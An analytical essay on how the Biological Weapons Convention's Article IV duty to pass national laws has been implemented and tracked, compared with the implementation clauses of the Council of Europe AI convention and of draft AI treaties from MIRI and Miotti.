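# The Biological Weapons Convention's duty to pass national laws, as a model for an AI treaty

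## What does Article IV require of a state?

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) bans the development, production, stockpiling, acquisition and retention of biological and toxin weapons. It opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and entered into force on 26 March 1975. By August 2024 it had 187 parties (states legally bound by it), according to the Arms Control Association's *The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) At A Glance*. It has no inspectorate. Revill, Borrie and colleagues (2021) note in *Preparing for Success at the Ninth Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention Review Conference* that it also lacks a standing organisation and binding verification; its support unit in Geneva then had three staff. A party can complain about another party to the UN Security Council, but five countries hold a veto there and the Council has never opened an investigation.

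That leaves much of the work to national governments. Article IV, an implementation clause, requires each party to put the ban into effect at home through its own laws, agencies and enforcement. An international agreement on artificial intelligence would need something similar, because governments would sign it while companies build most of the systems.

A treaty by itself rarely gives prosecutors a crime to charge someone with. In a "dualist" legal system, a treaty has no effect in domestic courts until the state passes a law to give it one. In a "monist" system, ratification automatically makes the treaty part of national law. The UN disarmament office's *Guide to Implementing the Biological Weapons Convention* (UNODA, 2023) says that monist states must still do more than ratify, because the BWC sets no penalties and gives no agency the authority to control transfers. A judge in a monist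 country could find that someone had broken the treaty and still have no sentence to impose. The guide also says that Article IV had no direct precedent in earlier arms limitation treaties.

### The wording

Article IV is one sentence long. It requires each party, "in accordance with its constitutional processes", to "take any necessary measures to prohibit and prevent" five activities involving the weapons and agents described in Article I: developing, producing, stockpiling, acquiring and retaining them. The duty applies "within the territory of such State, under its jurisdiction or under its control anywhere".

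The phrase about constitutional processes leaves the legal form to each country. Britain used an act of parliament in 1974, and Russia used a presidential decree in April 1992. Every state must still act, because the article uses the verb "shall".

"Any necessary measures" is the vaguest part of Article IV, which does not use the word "legislation". Pearson and Sims (1998), in *National Implementation Measures*, observe that most governments that reported any response had either passed a law or reviewed their existing laws and decided they were sufficient. The parties have never agreed on a checklist of measures, and UNODA advises each government to draw up its own based on the biological risks it faces and its legal system.

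The word "necessary" still sets a standard, though arguably one that changes with technology. In *The Biological Weapons Convention in the Age of Synthetic Nucleic Acids*, Alexanian, Berman and colleagues (2026) apply it to companies that make DNA to order from a digital sequence. They argue that parties must now control this trade because it could help someone acquire a dangerous pathogen or toxin without a natural sample. Every state that they believe hosts such companies already covers genetic material in its export controls. Far fewer cover it in their rules on domestic transfers, though the United States, Denmark and France do. Governments with the same duty have therefore adopted different controls, and the BWC has no body responsible for deciding which controls are necessary.

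The European Union has pressed for a strict reading of Article IV. The University of Bradford's *National Implementation*, a background brief, reports the EU's view that the article is an obligation of result and not simply one of conduct. An obligation of conduct requires a state to make a proper effort, while an obligation of result requires it to achieve the outcome. On the EU's reading, a government could hardly defend itself by pointing to a bill stalled in parliament. Taken to its extreme, this reading would put a state in breach whenever anyone on its territory made a weapon, however good its laws were. A more workable version is that the laws must be in force and work in practice.

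### Prohibiting and preventing

Prohibiting an activity means making it unlawful, in practice through penal legislation, which makes the activity a crime and sets punishments for it. Britain's Biological Weapons Act 1974, for example, uses the treaty's five verbs and allows life imprisonment.

Such a law is hard to draft because Article I bans any agent whose type or quantity has no peaceful justification, rather than listing banned germs. A culture that is lawful in a vaccine laboratory can therefore be unlawful in a weapons workshop. A statute that replaced this test of purpose with a list would permit whatever the list left out. Something similar happened under the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), the sister treaty of 1993, which defines its weapons in a similar way. In an update to *National Implementation Measures*, Pearson and Sims (1998) reviewed an early survey of national laws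 under that treaty and found that some appeared to cover only the chemicals in its schedules, which they called a serious omission.

Prevention requires different laws, most of them administrative. A state needs to license laboratories that hold dangerous agents, set security rules for storage and transport, and give officials the power to inspect and to stop shipments.

The United States acted on the two halves of Article IV, prohibition and prevention, at different times, and was late on both. It ratified the BWC in 1975 but did not enact its penal statute, the Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act of 1989, until May 1990, after a legislative effort that Pearson and Sims date back to 1973. For those fifteen years, Article IV bound the government, but there was no dedicated federal crime with which to charge a private citizen who made a biological weapon. Most of the preventive rules came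 later still. The Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act of 1996 required the health secretary to list the agents that could severely threaten public health and to regulate their transfer, with requirements for training, suitable laboratories and safeguards against criminal access.

Japan already had a law against biological weapons when the religious sect Aum Shinrikyo tried to make them. It passed a statute implementing the BWC in 1982, the year it joined, and Pearson and Sims record that in 1992 it reported having legislated on everything the treaty's information form asked about except import controls. Aum nevertheless worked on anthrax and botulinum toxin inside Japan. Pearson and Sims thought the sect was close to succeeding by March 1995, whereas Revill and colleagues describe its biological efforts as failed. That month Aum released the nerve gas sarin in the Tokyo subway,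 and Japan passed new laws within weeks, but these dealt with sarin and chemical weapons. Japan's case therefore shows that a state can prohibit biological weapons without preventing attempts to make them.

### How far the duty reaches

"Territory" is the simplest of the three terms that set the reach of Article IV. "Jurisdiction" includes places such as ships under the state's flag, and "control anywhere" includes places that a state runs but does not own, such as a military base abroad. None of the three clearly covers a citizen who works in a private laboratory in another country.

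Some states closed this gap themselves. Germany's War Weapons Control Act of November 1990 applies to acts that Germans commit abroad, and the American statute establishes jurisdiction over offences "by or against a national of the United States". In 1991, on an American initiative, the parties invited each state to consider doing the same, but only "if constitutionally possible".

### What the text leaves out

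Article IV leaves out much that a national statute would need. It does not expressly require criminal law, set a deadline, or require states to report or to put a national authority in charge. The five activities it covers also do not include use or transfer. Article III forbids transfer, but only as an undertaking by states, and the 1925 Geneva Protocol had already banned use in war. Omitting use and transfer matters less than it may seem, since nobody can use or sell a weapon without first making or acquiring it.

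The parties have tried to fill these gaps at review conferences, which they hold about every five years. A conference can record what the parties call an "additional understanding". Under the working definition quoted by Revill and colleagues, this is a text that either interprets a provision of the treaty or gives instructions, guidelines or recommendations for carrying it out.

The conference first addressed reporting, inviting states in 1980 to deposit the texts of their laws with the UN. The invitation had little effect, and by 1991, according to Pearson and Sims, the UN had mislaid the file. The 1991 conference repeated the invitation and added a yearly form with twelve yes-or-no questions. For each of three subjects (the ban itself, exports and imports), states report whether they have laws, regulations or other measures, and whether any of these have changed. The form belongs to the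 treaty's confidence-building measures, a set of annual information exchanges. The Arms Control Association describes these as politically binding, which means that a state that ignores them breaks a political commitment without violating the law.

In 1996, after Iran proposed amending the treaty to mention use, the conference instead reaffirmed that the convention effectively prohibits use under all circumstances. It also recognised that national measures should exclude the use of these weapons in terrorist or criminal activity. The conferences of 2006, 2011 and 2016 called for "legislative, administrative, judicial and other measures, including penal legislation", and for effective export controls. The 2006 conference recommended that each state name a national contact point. Conferences urged states without measures to act "immediately" or "without delay", but none set a deadline.

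These texts carry legal weight as aids to interpreting the treaty. The International Law Commission, the UN body that works on codifying international law, treats a later agreement between the parties about what their treaty means as an "authentic means of interpretation". Its conclusions, *Subsequent agreements and subsequent practice in relation to the interpretation of treaties*, add that such an agreement can narrow or widen the range of possible readings, and that its value may depend on how specific it is. The agreement does not settle every question of meaning on its own, and it does not amend the treaty.

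By that measure the BWC understandings are uneven. The 1996 sentence on use is hard to read as anything weaker than a statement of what the treaty means. The passage on penal legislation only "calls upon" states to act, so a government without a criminal statute could say that it had declined a recommendation. But three conferences in a row agreed by consensus to name penal legislation among the measures for carrying out Article IV, so it is hard to argue that criminal law is not "necessary" unless existing law is already sufficient. The same argument is much weaker for contact points or voluntary laboratory standards, which the conferences merely encouraged or noted as valuable.

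The parties have added nothing to this body of text since 2016. *The Final Document of the Review Conference and some reflections* (CBW Events, 2023) reports that the 2022 conference dropped its article-by-article review for lack of consensus. The conference instead set up a working group on seven subjects, including national implementation, with 60 days of meetings over four years. The group had used 50 of those days by the end of its eighth session. CBW Events said it had almost used "arguing over phrasing while biothreats develop" as the title of its report on that session.

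### Two later texts that ask for more

Article VII of the CWC makes binding much of what the BWC conferences could only urge. UN *Security Council Resolution 1540* (2004) obliges all states, whether or not they have joined any treaty, to adopt laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state actors, meaning people or groups, such as companies and terrorist organisations, that do not act for a state. The resolution's second operative paragraph deals with prohibition and its third with prevention, so it separates the two duties that Article IV combines in the phrase "prohibit and prevent".

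| | BWC Article IV | CWC Article VII | Resolution 1540, paragraphs 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | Parties to the BWC | Parties to the CWC | All states |
| Law required | "Any necessary measures"; no express demand for criminal law | Necessary measures, expressly including penal legislation | "Appropriate effective laws" against non-state actors, plus controls on storage, borders and exports |
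| Acts covered | Development, production, stockpiling, acquisition, retention | Everything the treaty forbids to a state, including use and transfer | Manufacture, acquisition, possession, development, transport, transfer and use, as well as attempts, assistance and financing |
| Nationals abroad | Not mentioned | Penal law must extend to them | Not mentioned |
| Reporting | None in the article; a yearly form since 1991 | Each party must inform the treaty's organisation of its measures | Paragraph 4 calls for a first report within six months |

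The CWC's firmer wording did not lead states to pass laws promptly. Pearson and Sims note that more than a year after the CWC entered into force, only 34 of its 108 parties had told its organisation what measures they had taken. BWC negotiators still wanted similar wording, and from 1997 they worked on a draft protocol whose clause on national measures borrowed heavily from Article VII of the CWC. In July 1998, however, the words "penal legislation" were still in square brackets, meaning they had not been agreed. The United States rejected the whole protocol in July 2001, which ended the chance of repairing Article IV by treaty.

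Resolution 1540 avoided that obstacle, which made it controversial. States normally take on legal duties by consenting to them, but here a Council of fifteen members wrote general rules, with no end date, for every country. India and Pakistan were among the states that objected in the Council's open debate in April 2004. They argued that the UN Charter gives the Council the task of responding to particular threats, and that laws for all states should be negotiated by all states. The Council's makeup added to the controversy, because its five permanent members all have nuclear weapons and can veto any later change to the rules.

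The resolution's defenders answered that UN members had already consented, since the Charter obliges them to carry out the Council's decisions and doesn't require a threat to peace to come from one named country. They also argued that the matter was urgent. The weapons treaties bound only their parties and barely covered terrorists or smugglers, and a new treaty would have taken years; talks on the BWC protocol had failed after six and a half years. As concessions to the critics, the text leaves states to legislate "in accordance with their national procedures", and its fifth paragraph states that the resolution is not meant to alter rights and duties under the existing treaties. The Council adopted it unanimously, with Pakistan voting in favour.

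The defenders have the stronger case on legality, but the objection still has some force on legitimacy. It also has a practical side, because the Council could impose the duty but only national legislatures could pass the laws, including legislatures in countries that had no say in the decision. The resolution invites other states to offer assistance to those that lack the means to comply, but it sets no penalty for a state that does not legislate.

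## How were missing national laws tracked, and what was found?

No international body examines each country's biological weapons laws and decides whether they are good enough. Evidence of missing laws comes from four partial sources: forms that governments fill in about themselves, tables that a Security Council committee compiles, legal surveys by a London organisation called VERTIC, and academic studies of the laws.

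### The yearly form

Form E is the BWC's yearly form on national legislation. An official answers its yes-or-no questions and sends it to the treaty's support unit, which makes it available to the other parties. Each government chooses whether the public can read it too. UNODA's *National Contact Points* lists preparing these submissions as one of the national contact point's duties.

No more than half the parties submitted their forms in any year before 2021, when Form E was already thirty years old. A missing form is hard to interpret, because the country may have no laws, or it may have excellent laws and an overworked ministry. Completed forms are also hard to interpret, because "yes" could refer to a full criminal statute or to one clause in a public health act, and the support unit does not check which. Even if Japan's 1992 form was accurate, it could not have alerted anyone to Aum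 Shinrikyo.

### The 1540 matrices

The Security Council set up a committee of its fifteen members to oversee Resolution 1540. Governments send the 1540 Committee reports on their laws, and its staff enter the contents in a table for each state, called the 1540 matrix. They add official information from other sources, including what the government has told other international organisations. As with Form E, nearly all the information comes from governments, but here someone outside the government decides how to mark it.

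The 1540 Committee (2020) approved its current matrix for the United States in December of that year, using a first report from 2004 and six later submissions. The section on prohibitions has twelve rows, which run from manufacture to financing and means of delivery. The first row, rearranged here so that each type of weapon has its own line, looks like this:

| Manufacture | National legal framework | Enforcement and penalties |
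|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | X: Atomic Energy Act | X: Atomic Energy Act; US Code Title 18, sections 831 and 832 |
| Chemical | X: Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 | X: Title 18, sections 229 and 229A; Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations |
| Biological | X: Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act of 1989 (Title 18, sections 175 and 175c) | X: Title 18, sections 175, 175a, 175c, 176 and 177 |

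An X means the Committee considers that the state has taken the required steps, or has cited a specific law or practice as evidence of them. A question mark means the references may be incomplete or irrelevant. A blank means the Committee has too little information to enter either mark.

The Committee warns that an X does not necessarily mean that a state has fully met its obligation, and it describes the matrices as "not a tool for measuring compliance". It says they are meant to guide technical assistance and its dialogue with governments. The right-hand column also contains less than a reader might expect. For the manufacture of biological weapons, it lists sections of the criminal code, two of which already appear in the column beside it, but no inspections, prosecutions or convictions.

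According to a background paper for a 2022 meeting on the resolution, the share of possible measures on record worldwide was 61 per cent for nuclear weapons, 58 per cent for chemical weapons and 50 per cent for biological weapons (cited in BWC Implementation Support Unit, 2022).

The figure counts measures rather than states, so it does not show that half the world's countries have no law against biological weapons. A country with a strong criminal statute and weak laboratory rules adds to both the measures in place and the measures missing. The figure also does not separate missing laws from laws that governments did not report. Some of the gap between the nuclear, chemical and biological categories may come from differences in reporting, since the nuclear and chemical fields have permanent agencies that collect information from governments and the biological field has none.

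The Committee's experts have few ways to fill the gaps. According to the Stimson Center's *The Implementation of UN Security Council Resolution 1540*, they have no agreed mandate to approach a government unprompted. They also may not directly suggest how a state should carry out the resolution. All the resolution's requirements formally carry equal weight, so the Committee cannot tell a small country which gap is the most dangerous. In 2011 the Security Council asked the Committee to consider a technical reference guide, but the guide never appeared.

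Many governments also find the reporting hard. A survey described by the Stimson Center reached 105 of the national officials who deal with the Committee. Only 34 replied, and many had trouble with reporting or were unsure of their role. The Center does see one side benefit in reporting, since it makes ministries of trade, health, finance and foreign affairs talk to each other.

### VERTIC's surveys

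VERTIC's legislation survey covers the law in much more detail than Form E, which has twelve questions. The survey, described in VERTIC's *Legislative Analysis Tools*, divides BWC implementation into 137 separate measures. It is part of a programme that VERTIC set up in 2008 to help governments with national implementation. VERTIC's *Background documents* also lists an early study of national laws to enforce the BWC, Angela Woodward's *Time to lay down the law*, from November 2003.

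The template lists the measures in its left-hand column. The analyst, who may be a government official or a member of VERTIC's staff, goes through the country's statutes, regulations and other official documents and enters each relevant provision in the right-hand column. A measure with nothing beside it is a gap. For example, if a criminal code punishes anyone who makes a biological weapon but does not mention transferring one, the cell for transfer stays empty.

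The analyst then summarises the gaps in a second document, the survey overview, and recommends how to close them. Those recommendations give legislative drafters a list of what a new bill should contain. The filled cells show them which existing laws the bill has to fit around. A country might need a new act, or might only need to amend its penal code and export rules.

An empty cell is not always a breach of Article IV, because VERTIC's list also covers duties under Resolution 1540 and under treaties on aviation, shipping, terrorism and international crimes. A government could also dispute whether a given measure is "necessary", and VERTIC has no power to insist. It surveys a country's laws when the government asks, or reviews a survey that officials have done themselves.

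VERTIC kept the template in-house until 2021. Publishing it let any government use the method, but a blank template does not show outsiders which countries have gaps. In August 2023, VERTIC and the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR) launched a public database of the measures that BWC parties have taken. UNIDIR's *Soft Launch of the Biological Weapons Convention National Implementation Measures Database* presents it as a way to compare national approaches and identify possible gaps.

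### Did Resolution 1540 lead to new laws?

In *Recent Developments in the National Implementation of Biological Weapons Convention*, the legal scholar Barry de Vries (2023) assessed the legislation that states had adopted and how far it was aimed at the BWC or at Resolution 1540. He found a clear increase in criminal laws on biological weapons over the previous 18 years, which he says "coincides" with the resolution's adoption in 2004.

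He also found that some of the laws deal with biological weapons in general, while others deal with them specifically in the context of terrorism. This difference is the best available clue to what caused the increase. Article IV applies to everyone within a state's jurisdiction, so a government that had only the BWC in mind would have little reason to write a law about terrorists. Resolution 1540 is about non-state actors, so terrorism laws fit it better.

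They could have looked the same without the resolution. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many governments were tightening their terrorism laws anyway, and the resolution itself grew out of the same fears. It is even harder to credit the general laws to the Security Council, because BWC review conferences called for penal legislation from 2006 onwards and VERTIC's programme began two years later. Since these pressures to legislate arrived within a few years of each other, their effects cannot be separated by looking at a rise over time.

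A better test would be to check whether countries outside the BWC, which had a duty to legislate under the resolution but not under the treaty, passed laws at the same rate as members. Parliamentary records might also show which obligation ministers cited when they introduced a bill. Without such evidence, it seems safe to say only that the resolution probably contributed, since it bound every state and set up a committee to collect reports, but nobody has shown how much.

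Article IV covers a company that makes a toxin weapon for a paying customer and a scientist who makes one without a political motive, but a law that punishes only terrorists could miss both. Counting such laws together with broader ones therefore overstates how far states have carried out the BWC.

### The chemical treaty's count

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a permanent secretariat at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which can provide figures that nobody can provide for the BWC. In 2013 the parties agreed on criteria that include seven "initial measures" every party's law should contain at a minimum. These include definitions, prohibitions, penalties, criminal law that applies abroad and a national authority to run the system.

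The secretariat then asks every government about them. In March 2025 it sent all 193 parties a request for an update with tables to fill in, and 136 replied. Staff compared the answers with earlier ones and queried the discrepancies. OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025) gives the position at the end of July:

| Implementing legislation | Parties | Share |
|---|---|---|
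| Covers all the initial measures | 130 | 67% |
| Covers some of them | 36 | 19% |
| None adopted, or none reported | 27 | 14% |

In 1998, fewer than a third of the parties had reported their measures. Progress since then has been large but slow. After 28 years, a third of the parties still had not reported a complete set of basic laws, even though the treaty's wording is firm and a secretariat sends reminders and reviews draft laws.

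These figures are also self-reported. When a government did not reply, the secretariat generally left its earlier entry unchanged. Some governments reported less complete laws than they had in previous years, which the OPCW attributes partly to poor record-keeping within those governments. However, 159 parties have sent the OPCW the text of some or all of their measures, which helps it check what they report.

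In its data, only nine of the 27 parties with no reported legislation (33 per cent) answered the 2025 request, compared with 77 per cent of the other 166. The comparison is slightly circular, since a country that never replies will tend to be counted among the 27. Still, the data suggest that, if BWC parties behave similarly, those that skip Form E are more likely than the rest to lack laws, and the submitted forms give too favourable a picture of how many parties have them.

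The chemical treaty's secretariat has provided a list of the governments that have yet to pass the required laws, and staff whose job is to contact them. The chemical figures do not prove that a secretariat causes states to legislate, because the treaty also spells out states' duties more fully.

### Laws without enforcement

These methods show little about what happens after a law is passed. In CBW Events' *National implementation at WG6* (2025), Richard Guthrie, who reports on BWC meetings, recalls that companies in past smuggling networks contributed to weapons programmes without the knowledge of the authorities in the countries they operated from. Some governments have the law but cannot afford to enforce it. Guthrie adds that without routine visits by international inspectors, states have less incentive to keep up rigorous controls at home.

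A law can also fail when someone tries to use it. In 2018, VERTIC reported that an error in the United States' biological weapons law, then 28 years old, had led to criminal charges being dropped. By February 2020, VERTIC had reported that the error was corrected. A matrix that lists section numbers would not reveal such an error.

Court records are better evidence of enforcement. VERTIC's *About the database* describes its public tracker of legal and administrative cases involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear materials. The cases need not involve terrorists. In 2021, for example, VERTIC wrote about a fine on Princeton University for exporting pathogens without a licence. But a country might have no cases because it has no offenders or because no one is looking for them.

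### What the Working Group has proposed

The BWC's parties have had a chance to improve this record in their Working Group, but they have given national implementation rather little attention there. Guthrie noted in August 2025 that the section on it was the shortest in the draft text and consisted mostly of encouragement.

The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), dated 1 October, has five paragraphs on national implementation. Under the draft, states "should be encouraged to strengthen, review, and update" their laws and policies on materials, technologies and science with both peaceful and hostile uses. The draft also encourages national contact points, voluntary codes of conduct and education. It sets no deadline and no minimum list of measures, and the five paragraphs do not mention penal legislation. The draft therefore calls for less on the content of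 national law than earlier review conferences did.

Its proposals on reporting are more concrete. Countries that struggle with the confidence-building forms could submit them in stages, with training and help from the support unit. The unit would compile factual information on the submissions to help states identify trends and "national implementation needs", and would run a platform with access to relevant laws. Its staff would grow from four to seven. These changes would probably bring in more forms and make them easier to use, but would not make anyone responsible for checking the answers.

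The group did not finish in December 2025 as planned, and added a session in February 2026. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that delegates at that session accepted a paragraph encouraging awareness-raising and education at the national level. In August they agreed on the whole section about confidence-building measures. By the end of that month, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), delegates had formally or informally agreed on 93.5 per cent of the text. Five small groups had met to work on disputed subjects, but none covered national implementation, perhaps because the text on it would require so little of states.

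All of this agreement is provisional. The group works by consensus, and if the report as a whole fails, no state is bound by the parts it accepted earlier. Iran and Russia had raised objections in recent sessions. In September, NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) described transfer controls as still deeply contested, with some states wanting easier access to materials and technology and others wanting to keep their right to refuse transfers.

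The last session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026, with five working days to settle the remaining issues. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat* reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres told delegates by video that the task was urgent. Any report the delegates adopt will contain only recommendations, which the parties would consider at their 2027 review conference, or earlier if they call a special conference.

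## Which AI agreements and treaty drafts require national laws?

Governments have so far adopted one binding treaty devoted to artificial intelligence, and it contains an implementation clause. Researchers have drafted others that would require much more of national law. One draft, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has wording very close to that of Article IV of the BWC, although it cites other precedents.

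### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, adopted a Framework Convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law in May 2024. BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* reports that the EU and 11 non-member countries, including the United States, Canada, Israel and Japan, also took part in the negotiations.

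Under Article 1(2), parties must "adopt or maintain" suitable legislative, administrative or other measures to carry out the convention. The word "maintain" lets a government rely on laws it already has, as many governments did under Article IV of the BWC. The list of measures resembles the one BWC review conferences used from 2006 onwards, but it does not mention penal legislation.

The AI convention also calls for stricter measures where harm to human rights, democracy or the rule of law is more likely or more severe. A government could closely regulate software that decides who receives welfare payments and leave a spam filter alone. Article IV has no such scale, because the BWC abolishes a class of weapons, while the AI convention regulates a technology that its parties want to keep using.

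Article 16 of the convention requires measures to identify and reduce risks, including documentation, monitoring and, where appropriate, testing before first use. The convention does not itself ban any AI system. It only obliges each party to "assess the need for a moratorium or ban" on uses that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, so a government that made this assessment in good faith and banned nothing would have complied.

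The convention is less strict about private companies than about the state. Under Article 3, each party must apply the convention to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other private activity, each party must "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the convention's purpose. It must declare whether it will do this by applying the same principles and obligations to companies or by taking "other appropriate measures", and it can change its declaration at any time.

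Unlike Article IV of the BWC, the convention lets each party choose how to address private actors. In their declarations, Norway promised to apply the convention's principles and obligations to them, and the EU said it would do the same through its AI Act. Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures" and did not say what they would be.

The convention also has broad exemptions. Parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, and it does not cover national defence. It also does not cover research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A company could therefore train a very powerful model and keep it in-house without the convention requiring any law to regulate this.

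Its follow-up arrangements are firmer than the BWC's. Each party must report within two years of joining, and periodically after that, on what it has done about both public and private uses of AI. This is a legal duty, unlike filing Form E. Article 26 also requires each party to set up or designate independent oversight at home. A Conference of the Parties, supported by the Council of Europe's secretariat, can recommend how to interpret and apply the convention and help to settle disputes. The Conference has no power under the convention to penalise a state with inadequate laws.

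None of this is in force yet. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 21 signatories in late October 2026, including the United States, Britain and Japan but not China. Only the EU had ratified, on 15 May 2026. According to BABL AI, the convention needs five ratifications to take effect, three of them from members of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member, so at least four more parties must ratify, including three members. Until then, no party owes a report, and nobody can tell how governments would interpret "appropriate".

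### MIRI's draft agreement

MIRI is an American research organisation that considers artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at all mental tasks, a threat to human survival. In November 2025 it published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which contains a full treaty text with commentary. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for this does not exist.

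Under Article I, each party "prohibits and prevents all such [superintelligence] development within their borders and jurisdictions" and may not permit activities that materially advance towards superintelligence. An undated version, titled *Article I*, appears on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Its wording, "shall prohibit and prevent", is even closer to the BWC's. Neither version includes the BWC's phrase about places under a state's "control anywhere", though both bar the state itself from developing superintelligence by any means.

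A prosecutor could hardly use Article I alone. The draft defines superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity, and nobody could safely prove in court that a system met that test. Under Article II, the parties are therefore to presume that developers who exceed the agreement's limits without authorisation were aiming at superintelligence. The BWC's test is whether someone had a peaceful purpose for holding an agent, whereas this draft uses a measurable quantity as a proxy for purpose.

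That quantity is the number of computing operations (FLOP) used in training. National law would have to enforce these compute thresholds:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Above 10²² FLOP but below the bans | Advance report, then approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Below 10²² FLOP | No report or approval |

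The upper limit is low by industry standards. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, three times the limit, and Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models had passed 10²⁴ by mid-2025. People could keep using those models, because Scher and colleagues consider it infeasible to recall models that anyone can download. MIRI's *Summary*, from May 2026, keeps the same thresholds.

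States would also have to regulate hardware. Article V requires them to find every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, and move it to a declared facility within 120 days. The authors calculate that 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so someone with a smaller, unmonitored cluster could break the reporting rule quite quickly but would struggle to complete a banned run.

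The thresholds could change at short notice. If delay would be a security risk, the head of the agreement's technical body could change them immediately for 30 days. Keeping the change longer would require approval from both the United States and China. A statute that specified "10²⁴" might soon be out of date, so legislators would probably have to refer to whatever limit was in force.

Article VIII extends the ban from computing to research, since better methods let developers build the same model with fewer operations. It restricts research on more powerful general-purpose training methods, on training spread across unmonitored sites, and on better AI chips. The technical body would classify each activity as "controlled", meaning governments must monitor it, or as "prohibited". Each party would have to ban prohibited research and prevent any entity in its jurisdiction from doing it.

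The article also bars parties from assisting prohibited research, including by funding, teaching or publishing it. The commentary gives the example of a company in one country that hires someone in a second country to operate chips in a third. Each of the three governments would have a duty to stop its part of the work. Article IV of the BWC is unclear about a similar case, in which a citizen works in a private laboratory abroad.

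Article IX contains the most explicit demand for legislation. Each party must create or empower a domestic agency to keep in touch with researchers working near the restricted fields and tell them where the limits are. For scale, Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff. The agency must also handle accidental discoveries and impose penalties strong enough to deter violations. Parties must enact or amend statutes "as necessary" to make those penalties possible.

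Article IX does not use the word "criminal", but the commentary says that penalties may need to be severe and mentions the fines and imprisonment in the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, so criminal penalties are evidently intended. The duty to legislate for penalties covers only restricted research. The draft requires states not to permit oversized training runs or hidden chips, but does not specify the sanctions. Governments would need further laws for Article X, which requires them to prevent retaliation against whistleblowers and makes contracts that silence whistleblowers unenforceable.

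Article IX of the version on the *If Anyone Builds It* website sets the same domestic duties as the November 2025 text, but the outside checks differ. Under the website version, an international agency would interview researchers and place auditors in high-risk organisations, whereas the November 2025 text gives these tasks to the United States and China.

### Where the MIRI wording comes from

Article I clearly resembles Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention, but neither the notes to it nor MIRI's *Summary* claims that likeness. The notes cite the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and a 1990s protocol against blinding laser weapons, and the *Summary* says that the article is modelled on Article I of the NPT. That NPT article restricts what nuclear-armed states may transfer or encourage. It does not tell governments to prohibit and prevent anything among their own citizens,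 so the NPT cannot be the only source of the wording.

The notes to Article IX cite American nuclear secrecy law, the US energy department, inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and a centre that gave Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work. The notes to Article XIV cite the BWC as a precedent for regular review conferences. The nearest thing to a precedent for national implementation is in the notes to Article V, which mention that the United States passed a law in 1998 to make private companies comply with the Chemical Weapons Convention, and amended its Clean Air Act after ratifying the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances.

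Scher and colleagues treat an earlier treaty as evidence that states can agree to a mechanism, but not as evidence that the mechanism will work for AI.

### What would happen to a state that failed

Under the MIRI draft, a party could question another party's conduct and expect a clarification within five days. An unresolved dispute could go to an Executive Council, which at first would consist of the United States and China. The Council could require more monitoring, make a state give up AI hardware, or call for sanctions. It would decide by consensus, so either country could veto a decision against itself.

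Article XII allows parties to bypass that veto. Any party could take "Protective Actions" if there was credible evidence that a state or anyone else was developing superintelligence in breach of specified articles. As a last resort, these actions include sabotage by cyberattack and military strikes on AI hardware. The Council would review whether the action complied with the agreement.

Article IX is not among the specified articles. A government that was late in passing its research law could face questions and perhaps sanctions, but Article XII would not authorise force against it for that alone. That would change if a company used the gap to start prohibited work, because the article covers private actors as well as states. The draft sets no deadline for passing the laws and does not require governments to submit them, so other parties might learn that a law was missing only after someone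 had exploited the gap.

### The 2023 compute cap treaty

Andrea Miotti, then at the AI company Conjecture, wrote an earlier and much shorter draft with Akash Wasil. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) lists the NPT, the Chemical Weapons Convention and an earlier AI treaty proposal as sources, but not the BWC.

Under Article II, each state would undertake to prohibit the "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP, by both civilians and armed forces. It would also have to ban human-level AI and superintelligence, regardless of how much computing power they needed. Developers and users of systems between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to show that they were following suitable safeguards, such as outside audits and information security.

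Miotti's ban reaches further than MIRI's, although both use the figure of 10²⁴ operations. MIRI's draft limits training and leaves existing models in use. Miotti's covers possession and use and states no exception for older models, so national law would have to deal with people who already had a large open model on their computers. Miotti's draft also counts calculations on 32-bit numbers, while MIRI's uses a 16-bit equivalent or the total number of operations, whichever is higher.

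Miotti's draft is much vaguer about domestic enforcement. Article V obliges each state to take "appropriate measures", build the infrastructure to enforce the treaty, and report where it has large concentrations of advanced chips. Article XI allows states to regulate more strictly than the treaty requires, and has them accept responsibility for regulating developers under their jurisdiction whose work could threaten national or global security. Neither article requires criminal penalties or names a domestic agency. States would negotiate later to create an international agency.

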